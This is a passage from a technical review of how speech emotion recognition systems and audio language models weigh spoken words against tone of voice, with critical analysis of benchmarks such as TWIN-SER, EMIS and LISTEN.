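But this doesn't show that the adapted encoder uses the tone of voice. The synthetic voices spoke texts designed to evoke the target emotion, so the words and the voice usually agreed. Gemini could have used either when it scored the clips, and the human raters heard both. None of the seven systems in the comparison worked from text alone, so we don't know how well a system could have done using only the words.

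### Words can dominate an emotion encoder

Even an encoder designed for emotion can represent the words more strongly than the feeling. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion2vec, an encoder pretrained for emotional speech. Developers of speech synthesisers often use emotion2vec to check whether a synthetic clip has the same emotion as a reference recording. They compute the cosine similarity of its vectors for the two clips, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

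Tsai and colleagues tested this method on sets of three clips by the same speaker: a reference, a clip with the same emotion but different words, and a clip with the same words but a different emotion. The method is correct if it rates the clip with the same emotion as more similar to the reference, and guessing would be correct half the time. For comparison, they also used sets in which all three clips had the same words. The table gives the results for CREMA-D.

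| Encoder | All three clips have the same words | Only the wrong clip has the reference's words |
|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec | 63.1% | 3.4% |
| HuBERT | 70.8% | 28.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.9% | 50.6% |

With emotion2vec, the method almost always picked the clip with the same sentence. On MSP-IMPROV it was right for 20.1% of the sets, and three versions of emotion2vec with further emotion training scored between 50% and 54%, still close to guessing. emotion2vec did much worse than chance at every depth of the network that Tsai and colleagues examined. The effect was weaker for wav2vec 2.0, perhaps because its last layer returns to encoding more acoustic information.

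How can a classifier still get good results from such vectors? Suppose the first two numbers in a vector represent the sentence and the last two represent the emotion:

- Reference, sentence A and angry: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- Sentence B and angry: (0, 3, 1, 0)
- Sentence A and sad: (3, 0, 0, 1)

All three vectors have length √10. The cosine similarity between the reference and the other angry clip is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 10 = .1, and between the reference and the sad clip it is (9 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = .9. The method picks the sad clip, although the last two numbers identify the emotion perfectly. A classifier that learned to ignore the first two numbers would make no mistakes. Tsai and colleagues suggest that trained classification layers do something like this, which would explain why emotion2vec can work well as the basis of a classifier.

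The experiment shows that word-related information can take up far more of a vector than emotion does, which matters once a classifier is trained on data in which the words predict the label. It doesn't show that a classifier uses the words to judge emotion. Two recordings of the same sentence contain the same vowels and consonants in the same order, and this alone could make their vectors similar, whatever the sentence means.

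### Why training favours the stronger cue

A simple classifier might receive two numbers, one for the words and one for the voice. For a happy clip the inputs are 3 and 1, and for a sad clip they are -3 and -1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "happy" if the sum is positive. In every training clip the words and the voice express the same emotion, so either number alone would be enough for a perfect score.

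Both weights start at zero. Each step of ordinary gradient training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight for the words grows three times as fast as the weight for the voice. When the weights reach .3 and .1, a happy clip scores .3 × 3 + .1 × 1 = 1, with .9 coming from the words. A clip with happy words in a sad voice scores .3 × 3 + .1 × (-1) = .8, so the classifier labels it "happy".

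More training on the same kind of data wouldn't correct this, because the weights would keep the same ratio. Training on clips in which the words mislead would change the ratio, as would training on a label that the words barely predict, such as arousal. Real networks have many layers and the cues interact, but the example shows that a model can rely mostly on the words even when the voice is just as informative.

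Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, observed how quickly a model learns from words in a different task. Their system hears a question and a spoken passage and has to mark the part of the passage that contains the answer. It converts WavLM's vectors into a sequence of discrete units and gives these to a language model pretrained on text. The team prepared three versions of the recordings:

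- natural speech;
- "lexical" speech, with pitch and loudness flattened to their averages, which leaves the words intelligible but sounds robotic;
- "prosodic" speech, with all frequencies above 300 Hz filtered out, which removes most of the detail that distinguishes words but keeps much of the melody and rhythm.

They trained a model on each version and tested each model on all three versions. The scores below are F1 scores for the overlap between the marked part and the correct one. Replacing the speech with white noise gave a score of about 6.

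| Training data | Tested on natural speech | Tested on lexical speech | Tested on prosodic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 36.0 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
| Lexical | 29.3 | 33.4 | 8.2 |
| Prosodic | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

The model trained on natural speech lost six points without the variation in pitch and loudness, but 25 without most of the word information. The model trained on prosodic speech did much better on speech missing most of the word information, with 18.3, so that speech contained useful information that the first model hadn't learned to use.

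The filter left many words recoverable. A speech recogniser trained on filtered speech got 44.5% of the words wrong. However, lowering the cut-off from 400 to 200 Hz roughly doubled the recogniser's error rate without significantly reducing the question-answering score, so leftover words probably don't explain all of that score.

Chi and colleagues then trained a model on all the prosodic recordings plus 5% of each of the other two sets. Its error on natural and lexical speech quickly fell to the level of its error on prosodic speech, although the prosodic recordings made up more than 90% of the training data. A model trained on all three sets in full ended up worse on prosodic speech than the models trained on fewer recordings with clear words.

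A small share of recordings with clear words was thus enough for the model to start learning from them. This only partly supports the idea that the same process occurs in emotion recognition. The evidence is error curves, which show how fast the model learned from each kind of speech but not what it would do if words and prosody conflicted. The questions were also about names, places and dates, so the model was right to use the words, and the language model had already been trained on a large amount of text.

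### When more speech data makes emotion recognition worse

Training on words can also weaken a model's representation of tone. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* shows this with a contrastive model, which turns audio clips and written captions into vectors in the same space. Training moves each clip towards its own caption and away from other clips' captions. To classify a new clip, the model compares it with the names of the possible categories and picks the closest.

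In the paper, Abdul Basit Tonmoy added a large set of speech to the training data, including about 150,000 recordings of single words and 70,000 of read sentences. He then measured accuracy on keyword spotting (recognising which of 35 words somebody spoke) and on emotion recognition with RAVDESS. Keyword accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, while emotion accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

The drop on RAVDESS means that the model's vectors had become less informative about tone. It isn't the lexical shortcut itself, because RAVDESS has the same two sentences in every emotion and a model can't gain or lose by guessing the emotion from their meaning.

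This happens because the captions contain only the words. If one person says "stop" angrily and another says it cheerfully, both recordings have the caption "stop", and training moves them towards the same point. The model has to distinguish "stop" from "left" and "yes", but not an angry "stop" from a cheerful one. Whisper's training is similar, since angry and cheerful versions of a sentence have nearly the same transcript. That could be why its unmodified encoder did poorly in the probes by Schuhmann and colleagues, although neither study tests this connection.

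Tonmoy next tried to restore the lost ability by training the model further on the 7,442 clips of CREMA-D. Each caption combined one of 12 sentences with an emotion, such as "Don't forget a jacket" and "angry". Many of the wrong captions had the same sentence with another emotion, so the model could find the right one only by using the tone.

The comparison set contains 29,428 clips from the existing training data, four times as many as CREMA-D has. Their captions mention vocal emotion, such as a man yelling near some ducks or a child crying in the rain. A model can usually match these clips to their captions by recognising other sounds, such as the ducks or the rain.

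| Training after the speech data was added | Keyword accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 21.1% |
| CREMA-D, 150 steps | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| CREMA-D, 400 steps | 83.2% | 53.7% |
| Clips with emotional captions, same number of passes as CREMA-D at 150 steps | 92.9% | 21.0% |

Training on CREMA-D raised the model's emotion accuracy well above the original 34.8% and lowered its keyword accuracy by about five points. The model could therefore represent both kinds of information. Training on the larger collection did not improve emotion accuracy, even though every caption included the emotion.

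However, CREMA-D and RAVDESS both contain actors speaking a few fixed sentences in English, so some of the improvement may come from training on recordings that resemble the test recordings. Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run.

Another experiment avoids the first problem by keeping the audio the same. Tonmoy replaced the 25,392 different captions of the larger collection with only 16, like "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person". The ducks and the rain were still audible, but they no longer helped to find the right caption. In three runs with each set of captions, average emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% with the old captions to 31.0% with the new ones, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. Grouping clips with similar scenes in training, without changing their captions, had no such effect.

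This is good evidence that the choice of captions determines what the model learns from a recording. The new captions are close to ordinary emotion labels, so the experiment partly amounts to training an emotion classifier, but the old captions also named the emotions and didn't help. The benefit was much smaller outside acted speech with fixed sentences. On IEMOCAP's dialogues, the new captions raised emotion accuracy from 20.4% to 22.3%, about a fifth of the gain on RAVDESS.

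## How do clips with conflicting words and tone expose the shortcut?

A low score on incongruent clips is not enough to show that a model relies on the words, because a model that recognised neither the words nor the tone would also be wrong most of the time. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by scoring each answer twice, once against the tone label and once against the word label.

### Scoring each answer twice

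Suppose a test has 100 sentences, 25 for each of four emotions, and an actor speaks every sentence in all four tones. The words and the tone agree in 100 of the 400 clips and conflict in the other 300.

A model that uses only the words gives the same answer for all four versions of a sentence. It scores 100% against the word label but only 25% against the tone label, because it gets all 100 congruent clips right and none of the incongruent ones. A model that guesses at random also scores 25% against the tone label, so overall accuracy on tone can't distinguish the two. Accuracy against the word label can, because the guessing model scores only 25% there too.

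Real models probably fall somewhere between relying only on words and relying only on tone. A model that classifies 70% of the clips by their words and the other 30% by their tone scores .7 × .25 + .3 × 1 = .475 against the tone label and .7 × 1 + .3 × .25 = .775 against the word label. A model that classifies 30% of the clips by their tone and guesses at random for the rest has the same tone score, .3 × 1 + .7 × .25 = .475, but its word score is only .25.

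| Model | Tone label, all clips | Word label, all clips | Tone label, incongruent clips | Word label, incongruent clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every clip | 25% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Listens to every clip | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reads 70%, listens to 30% | 47.5% | 77.5% | 30% | 70% |
| Listens to 30%, guesses for 70% | 47.5% | 25% | 47.5% | 17.5% |

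In this design, the tone score T depends only on the share of clips the model classifies by tone. The model gets all of those right and a quarter of the others, whether it classifies them by their words or guesses. The share classified by tone is therefore (4T − 1) / 3, and the same formula with the word score gives the share classified by words. For the model in the fourth row, these shares are (4 × .475 − 1) / 3 = .3 by tone and (4 × .775 − 1) / 3 = .7 by words.

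A real network is more likely to weigh both cues in every clip than to switch between them, so these shares summarise its behaviour rather than describe how it works. The formulas also apply only if every sentence appears in every tone. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used this design for EMIS, a set of synthesised clips with 104 sentences in four tones each, and scored the answers against both labels.

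### Acted, found and synthesised clips

Actors can speak the same words in several tones, which provides human speech with a known target emotion. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) compares clips from CREMA-D and a similar collection, VESUS, in which one speaker says the same or nearly the same words with different emotions. These pairs can show whether a model responds to the voice, but not whether it relies more on the words, because most of the sentences are too neutral to suggest a competing emotion. Actors could speak emotional sentences in a conflicting tone instead, but they may sound less convincing. Another problem with public recordings is that models may have been trained on them. *Represented but Ignored* notes that the training data of two audio language models, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, include widely used emotion datasets, so a good score on one of these datasets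 may partly reflect memorization.

Other researchers look for conflicts in recordings that already exist. The LISTEN benchmark, from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), includes clips from a collection of sarcastic television dialogue. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, searched eNTERFACE'05, MELD and CMU-MOSEI, a collection of online opinion videos, with an automatic score:

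1. They looked up the valence, arousal and dominance of each word in a published word list and averaged the values over the transcript.
2. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast estimated the same three values from the audio.
3. They calculated the distance between the two sets of values. If the words have (.6, .2, .3) and the audio has (−.2, .4, .1), the distance is √(.64 + .04 + .04), or about .85.
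4. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in the training data, one for small and one for large distances, and used them to calculate the probability that a clip belongs to the second curve.

The clips are natural in that nobody designed the conflict, but it is hard to tell which of them conflict. Two people who judged 180 eNTERFACE'05 clips agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was .46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When Jing and Laban rebuilt the score with different text and audio models, the new scores barely correlated with the old ones (.05 to .20). They also had to exclude a fifth of the MELD test clips, mostly very short remarks, because none of their words were in the list.

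The audio model in step 2 is also a problem, because models of this kind base part of their valence estimate on the words. If somebody says "I'm so happy for you" in a miserable voice, the model may rate the voice as more pleasant than it sounds, and then the score won't show the conflict.

Clips with a high score can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to conflict. On CMU-MOSEI, Jing and Laban found that the odds of an error by GPT-audio, OpenAI's audio language model, rose by 20% for each standard deviation increase in the score. But they rose by 22% when the model received only the transcript. Conflict between the words and the voice can't have caused those errors, because the model never received the voice. The transcripts may have been harder to classify.

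Clips found in existing datasets also usually have only one emotion label, so a model's answers can't be scored against the words and the tone separately. In eNTERFACE'05, the sentence reveals the emotion, so a model that used only the words could classify every clip correctly, including those with the highest conflict scores.

Speech synthesis avoids most of these problems, since researchers can combine any sentence with any tone and produce thousands of clips cheaply. The main risk is that the synthesiser doesn't express the intended tone. In a listening test by Corrêa and colleagues, people recognised the intended emotion in 39% to 62% of synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, and in 70.8% of human recordings. A model that judged such clips exactly as people do would seem to fail the test, because its answers would often differ from the intended emotion.

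Filtering out unclear clips can introduce its own bias. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made the CREMA-ASIS dataset by cloning the tone of CREMA-D recordings and filtering the results with an emotion classifier built on Whisper. This filtering may favour clips that similar classifiers get right.

### TWIN-SER, a benchmark of conflicting clips

Peng, Huang and colleagues (*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, 2026) tested dedicated classifiers and audio language models on TWIN-SER, a set of 378 synthesised clips. The set has 230 clips in Chinese and 148 in English, and lasts about 19 minutes in total.

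1. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote lines and scenarios in which the speaker's emotion differs from the one the words suggest. In one, somebody has to wish a person they dislike a happy birthday and does so perfunctorily.
2. Gemini gave each line a tone label and a word label from seven emotions. The birthday greeting has the tone label "neutral" and the word label "happy".
3. The speech synthesiser Doubao-Seed-TTS 2.0 spoke each line in one of 21 voices, chosen at random.
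4. Twelve people checked whether each clip clearly conveyed the intended emotion, and the team discarded those that were weak or ambiguous.

TWIN-SER appears to be a new name for CASE, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in January 2026. Several people worked on both papers, which describe the same number of clips, voices and checkers and link to the same code repository. Both papers also report the same scores, to two decimal places, for the existing models and for the new fusion method published with each benchmark (59.38%). The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. One small difference is that Huang and colleagues say human experts wrote the lines with Gemini's help.

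The checkers were linguistics colleagues from the team's own institution. Neither paper reports how many clips they rejected, how well they agreed, or how often a listener could name the emotion without knowing the intended one. The last figure matters most, because confirming that a voice sounds sad is easier than choosing "sad" from seven options. Without it, we don't know how well a careful human listener would score.

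Nobody seems to have checked the word labels in the same way, and some are debatable. The line "You're getting so mad over this little game, it's actually adorable" has the word label "angry", though it is one friend teasing another. A calm remark that the building is on fire has the word label "tension" in the CASE paper and "fear" in the TWIN-SER paper. Anyone scoring models against the word labels would need to check them first.

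Peng and colleagues built most of the dedicated classifiers by freezing a pretrained encoder, averaging its vectors over each clip and training a small classifier on about 66 hours of speech from six datasets. One of the datasets was ESD, a collection of acted speech in English and Chinese. The HuBERT classifier was 80.1% accurate on ESD's test clips but 32.9% accurate on TWIN-SER. The Whisper classifier did best of the existing systems on TWIN-SER, with 47.3%. The two audio language models, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 32.5% and 34.7%.

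These scores may come from 383 clips rather than 378. HuBERT's 32.90% and Whisper's 47.26% correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 383 (126 and 181), but not out of 378. A difference of five clips would hardly affect the results.

### Did the words cause the low scores?

ESD repeats the same sentences across its five emotions, much as RAVDESS, another acted dataset, does. The words therefore don't help on either dataset, so the classifier's 80.1% on ESD, where chance is 20%, must come from the voice. Peng and colleagues nevertheless describe both datasets as biased towards the meaning of the words. They take the fall to 32.9% on TWIN-SER as clear evidence that existing systems fail when words and tone conflict, but this leaves open why using the voice stopped working there.

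Misleading words are one possible reason. TWIN-SER contains only conflicting clips, so a pure reader would score 0% against the tone label. A guesser would get one in seven right, or 14%. HuBERT's 32.9% rules out pure reading, but it is compatible with almost any mixture:

- A model that listens to 33% of the clips and reads the other 67% scores .33.
- A model that listens to 22% and guesses for the rest, without ever using the words, scores .22 + .78 / 7, which is also about .33.

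The first model would score 67% against the word labels, and the second would score 11%. This score would do much to settle the question, but Peng and colleagues don't report it for any system. Their confusion matrices, which count how often a system gives each answer for each correct label, use only the tone labels.

The errors Peng and colleagues describe are only weak evidence that the models read the words. HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 often answered "angry" or "surprised", which they attribute to acoustic features overriding the words, nearly the opposite of a lexical shortcut. None of the six systems with published confusion matrices recognised any of the 61 fear and disgust clips. Peng and colleagues partly attribute this to the small number of such clips in TWIN-SER, but the systems didn't train on TWIN-SER, so the shortage can't have stopped them from learning those emotions.

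A second possible reason is that TWIN-SER was new to the classifiers, whereas ESD was part of their training data. The two papers also tested the systems on the datasets Emo-Emilia, EMOVO (Italian) and EmoDB (German), which were new to the classifiers too but have no deliberate conflicts between words and tone. All three have seven emotions, like TWIN-SER, so they make a fairer comparison than ESD, which has five.

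| System | ESD | TWIN-SER | Emo-Emilia | EMOVO | EmoDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 80.1% | 32.9% | 34.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| WavLM | 77.4% | 34.2% | 35.6% | 30.7% | 64.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21.8% | 25.6% | 19.6% | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| Whisper | 84.5% | 47.3% | 50.5% | 43.1% | 68.8% |
| emotion2vec | 51.4% | 31.5% | 52.8% | 33.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.0% | 32.5% | 69.6% | 26.9% | 74.2% |
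| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.6% | 34.7% | 70.6% | 27.9% | 87.9% |

HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper each did about as badly on Emo-Emilia as on TWIN-SER, and worse on EMOVO. Most of their drop from ESD to TWIN-SER would therefore probably have occurred on any unfamiliar set of clips, even without conflicting words. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier was close to chance even on ESD, so we can't tell from its low score on TWIN-SER whether conflicting words affected it.

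Whisper's ranking is also hard to explain by reliance on words. Its encoder should contain the most accessible word information, yet it scored highest among the existing systems on clips whose words mislead. Its 84.5% on ESD also shows that a frozen Whisper encoder preserves a good deal of emotional tone, contrary to Schuhmann and colleagues' claim that unmodified Whisper encoders fail to capture emotion.

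The two audio language models, by contrast, scored about 70% on Emo-Emilia and less than 35% on TWIN-SER, as we would expect if they used the words and the words usually pointed to the right emotion on Emo-Emilia. But they scored even lower on EMOVO, where the paper reports no deliberate conflict between words and tone, so their low TWIN-SER scores may have another cause. A test of whether they follow the words would need to compare their answers with both the emotion in the words and the emotion in the tone.

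### Synthesised speech can cause the same collapse

TWIN-SER also differs from the other datasets in the table because its speech is synthetic. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, showed that synthesis alone can reduce an emotion classifier's performance to chance. They used TESS, where the words don't reveal which of the seven emotions the speaker expresses.

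The team transcribed the human recordings automatically and used speech synthesisers to voice the transcripts with a target emotion. Four annotators removed the clips that didn't clearly express that emotion. They then fine-tuned one emotion2vec model on human speech and another on synthesised speech, and tested each on both. The team repeated the experiment with IEMOCAP, using four emotions.

| Training speech | TESS, human | TESS, synthesised | IEMOCAP, human | IEMOCAP, synthesised |
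|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.6% | 15.3% | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Synthesised | 15.0% | 91.8% | 55.7% | 89.2% |

On TESS, the model trained on human speech fell from 99.6% on human recordings to 15.3% on synthesised ones, where chance is about 14%. The lexical shortcut can't explain the drop, since both tests used the same kind of uninformative sentence. The model trained on synthesised speech did just as badly on the human recordings, where it recognised every neutral clip but almost none of the others. It scored 91.8% on synthesised clips, so those clips did contain usable cues to emotion. Each model seems to have learned cues that worked for only one kind of speech.

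The 99.6% figure probably overstates how well the first model recognised emotion in human speech. TESS has only two speakers, so its training data very likely included both voices.

On IEMOCAP the drop was smaller, from 71.3% to 49.6%. This could be a sign of reading the words, because IEMOCAP's words do suggest the emotion and stay the same when a synthesiser speaks them. But the evidence is weak, because IEMOCAP had four emotions in this experiment and TESS had seven, so chance accuracy was higher on IEMOCAP. Its human recordings also vary more in their speakers and sentences.

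Ge and colleagues next tried to find out which stage of speech synthesis causes the problem. The synthesiser CosyVoice 2 has three stages. A language model first turns the text into speech tokens, which are discrete units of sound. A second network turns the tokens into a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies in the sound change over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The team replaced the output of the early stages with data from the human TESS recordings and measured emotion2vec's accuracy.

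| Speech | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human recording | 83.9% |
| Spectrogram from the recording, then vocoder | 82.4% |
| Tokens from the recording, then the last two stages | 84.1% |
| All three stages, starting from text | 34.6% |

In the last two rows, the original recording guided the voice and tone. Speech that had passed through the last two stages was as easy to classify as the original recording, so the artificial sound had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply only when the language model chose the tokens. This was partly because many of the resulting clips didn't express the emotion well. Accuracy rose to about 50% after annotators removed the unclear ones, but a gap of more than 30 points remained.

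The annotators may have been too lenient. They knew the target emotion and only had to decide whether each clip expressed it, so a listener choosing among seven emotions might still find some of the clips they kept ambiguous.

The size of the gap also varies with the synthesiser and the classifier. On TESS sentences spoken by two of OpenAI's commercial systems, emotion2vec scored 46.4% and 64.2%, far above 15.3%. Two other classifiers had no gap on TESS. C²SER, an emotion recogniser built on a language model, scored 47.5% on the human recordings and 54.6% on the synthesised ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.1% and 26.5%. Ge and colleagues conclude that even these classifiers have a significant gap, but the TESS figures don't support that.

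We can't tell how much synthesis contributes to the low scores on TWIN-SER, because nobody has reported results on clips from the same synthesiser without a conflict between words and tone. The obvious control would have the same 21 voices speak the same lines in a tone that matches the words. If HuBERT scored about 33% on those clips too, conflict would not be the cause. If it scored much higher, the conflicting words would be the likely cause, although the classifier could be getting the matching clips right from the words alone. A third set, with neutral words spoken in each tone, would show whether it could recognise the synthesised tones without interference from the words.

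The gap between human and synthetic speech also affects the test by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, which used neutral synthetic speech. The fine-tuned system's valence score still shows that it used the words, because unfamiliar speech could only lower the score. The frozen system's score of almost zero is harder to interpret. That system may not have used the words, or it may use them in human speech but have failed to do so in synthetic speech.

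## Do audio language models listen to the voice or read the words?

EMIS scores every answer against both the tone and the words, which TWIN-SER does not. Corrêa and colleagues used it to test four audio language models. When the words named an emotion, the models nearly always answered with that emotion, whatever the voice sounded like. When the words were less explicit, the results varied by model. In other tests, some audio language models did use the voice, though not much.

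### When the words name the emotion

To build EMIS, Corrêa and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences. Explicit sentences contain the name of an emotion, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" Implicit sentences convey it through the situation, such as "I can't stop smiling after our date last night." The rest are neutral. Three speech synthesisers (CosyVoice 2, F5-TTS and StyleTTS 2) each spoke every sentence in four tones (angry, happy, neutral and sad) copied from acted recordings in ESD, which produced 1,248 clips.

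The team prompted the models to judge only the tone of voice, ignore the meaning of the words and answer with one of the four emotions. Guessing would score 25%. The ranges in the table cover the three synthesisers, and the last row shows a dedicated classifier that the team fine-tuned on ESD for comparison.

| Model | Explicit: tone label | Explicit: word label | Implicit: tone label | Implicit: word label | Neutral: tone label | Neutral: word label |
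|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 (2025) | 26% | 96–97% | 25–30% | 89–92% | 30–38% | 8–11% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 25–29% | 94–100% | 30–38% | 66–83% | 38–41% | 77–87% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 26% | 97–99% | 29–30% | 69–76% | 21–27% | 7–12% |
| SALMONN (2024) | 27–29% | 80–90% | 26–33% | 21–30% | 26–37% | 71–92% |
| Dedicated classifier | 48–53% | 27–31% | 46–53% | 31–33% | 47–50% | 1–9% |

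On explicit sentences, all four models scored close to a model that uses only the words, which gets 100% against the word label and 25% against the tone label. Audio Flamingo 3 matched those scores exactly on the clips from StyleTTS 2.

Explicit sentences, though, contain a word such as "happy" that is also one of the four permitted answers, so a model could get this result by repeating a word it had recognised. With implicit sentences, where that isn't possible, DeSTA2 still agreed with the words about 90% of the time, but Audio Flamingo 3 did so less often and its accuracy on tone rose to as much as 38%. SALMONN was near chance on both labels, so it made little use of the words or the voice. It may have defaulted to "neutral" unless it recognised the name of an emotion, since it also chose "neutral" for most of the neutral sentences.

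Conflicting words can't explain all of the low tone scores either. DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio answered "neutral" for only about a tenth of the neutral sentences and named an emotion for the rest, but Qwen2-Audio's choice matched the voice no more often than a random guess would have.

Corrêa and colleagues summarise the results with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Across all four models, the answers had a V of .65 with the word labels and .08 with the tone labels. The association with tone is statistically significant, so the voice had some influence, but with nearly 5,000 answers even a small influence would be significant.

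Human listeners recognised the intended tone in only 39% to 62% of these clips, so 100% isn't a realistic target for a model. But the dedicated classifier scored about twice the chance level on the same clips, though it had the advantage of training on recordings from the dataset that supplied the tones. Its score still shows that the clips contained usable cues to the tone, and the audio language models made little use of them.

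*DEAF* (2026), a wider benchmark of audio language models, builds on EMIS. It adds clips whose words conflict with the background sounds or with the speaker's age or gender.

### When the words are neutral or absent

Audio language models can do poorly on sentences that don't suggest any emotion, as well as on those with misleading words. Ge and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni (2025) and GPT-4o Audio (2024) on both neutral and emotional wording. On two collections in which the transcript usually suggests the emotion, the two models averaged 73.3% accuracy. On TESS and CREMA-D, where speakers say the same sentences in every emotion, they averaged 19.6%. The prompt offered seven emotions, so random guessing would score about 14%.

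The gap is large, but differences in wording may not fully explain it. Ge and colleagues didn't measure how well a model could do from the transcripts alone, and the collections differ in more than their words. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had a similar gap in the same study, scoring 65.1% on IEMOCAP and 30.8% on RAVDESS, but IEMOCAP had only four emotions.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* covers more cases with human recordings. Its benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of clips:

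- neutral words in various tones, mostly from acted datasets such as CREMA-D, TESS and RAVDESS;
- words that match the tone, from IEMOCAP, MELD, MSP-Podcast and similar datasets;
- words that conflict with the tone, from sarcastic television dialogue;
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs in IEMOCAP.

The figures below are for questions in which the model received only the recording.

| | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
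|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly | 12.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority baseline | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |

When the words were neutral, all three models scored well above both baselines, so they must have recognised some of the tones. Their most common mistake was to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 43% of the angry clips and 55% of the sad ones. The LISTEN paper interprets this as over-reliance on the words. But Gemini also answered "neutral" for most of the laughs and sighs, which have no words. The models may instead choose "neutral" when they are unsure.

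A different comparison provides better evidence that words interfere. For some questions, the model received a written transcript along with the recording. The transcript only repeated the words in the recording, but Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on clips with neutral words fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. The share of angry clips it recognised fell from 38% to 11%, and it called 76% of them neutral when it had the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so the interference isn't universal. The wording of the question also changed, from how the speaker sounds to how the words and voice together convey the speaker's feelings, and this may have affected both models.

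On the wordless clips, all three models scored below the majority baseline. They may still have recognised some emotion, because a model can score below this baseline just by varying its answers. LISTEN therefore also reports how often a model would be right if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random. For example, if a model answers "sad" 70% of the time and "angry" 30%, and the correct answer is sad for 40% of clips and angry for 30%, random assignment would be right .7 × .4 + .3 × .3 = 37% of the time.

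On the wordless clips, this baseline is between 9% and 13% for the three models, and they beat it by 6 to 11 points. This advantage must have come from the sound, since the clips contain no words. The task may be harder than it appears, because IEMOCAP's annotators watched the scene before they labelled a sigh, while the models heard only the sigh.

Some results for fixed sentences are much better than these. In the TWIN-SER study, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 87.9% on EmoDB. Either the model can recognise clearly acted emotions from the voice, or it had seen these recordings in training, which is plausible because EmoDB has been public since 2005.

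### Matching words and sarcasm in LISTEN

When the words matched the tone, the three models scored between 36.4% and 38.8% from the transcript alone and between 36.6% and 42.4% from the recording. The voice seems to have added very little. Qwen3-Omni gained the most from the recording, 3.7 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.2 points lower than it did from the transcript.

When Chen and colleagues reused LISTEN, they found a problem with its transcript scores. The benchmark uses one label for both the words and the voice in these clips, on the assumption that they match, and that label usually comes from annotators who heard the voice. For instance, the line "Somebody please call 911" is labeled happy even when the question is about the words. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B (2025), a text-only model, classify the transcripts for 651 such questions as positive, negative or neutral, and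 it agreed with LISTEN's labels on only 36.9%.

The labels may therefore partly explain the low transcript scores. But when labels reflect the voice, access to the audio should clearly raise a model's score, and the three models gained almost nothing from it.

On the sarcastic clips, no model beat the majority baseline when given only the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6% when it also had the transcript. This part of the benchmark has only 381 questions, so each score has a margin of error of at least five percentage points, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

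The models mostly chose happiness, neutral, surprise or sadness when given the transcripts, but mostly chose ridicule or frustration when given the recordings. The LISTEN paper concludes that the models can detect sarcasm but can't identify the emotion behind it.

The change could also come from the wording of the questions. Most of the transcript questions ask what the words express, while the recording questions ask about the speaker's voice or feelings. One speaker calls a party "fantastic" and adds that hearing about it "never gets old". A reader asked how that speaker feels might suspect sarcasm from the words alone. Two of the seven transcript questions that the LISTEN team lists ask about the speaker's feelings, but the team doesn't report the answers to them separately, so we can't check whether the wording made a difference.

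### Judging words and voice separately

Chen and colleagues asked models to judge both the emotion of the voice (from eight options) and the sentiment of the words (positive, negative or neutral) in the same answer. The test clips come from their synthetic dataset CREMA-ASIS, in which a synthesiser speaks Reddit comments in the tone of acted recordings from CREMA-D. The full dataset has 77,559 clips in five tones, and 5,879 of those clips are for testing.

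| Model | Voice correct | Words correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio-mini (2025) | 17.4% | 71.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 35.6% | 66.9% | 20.7% |
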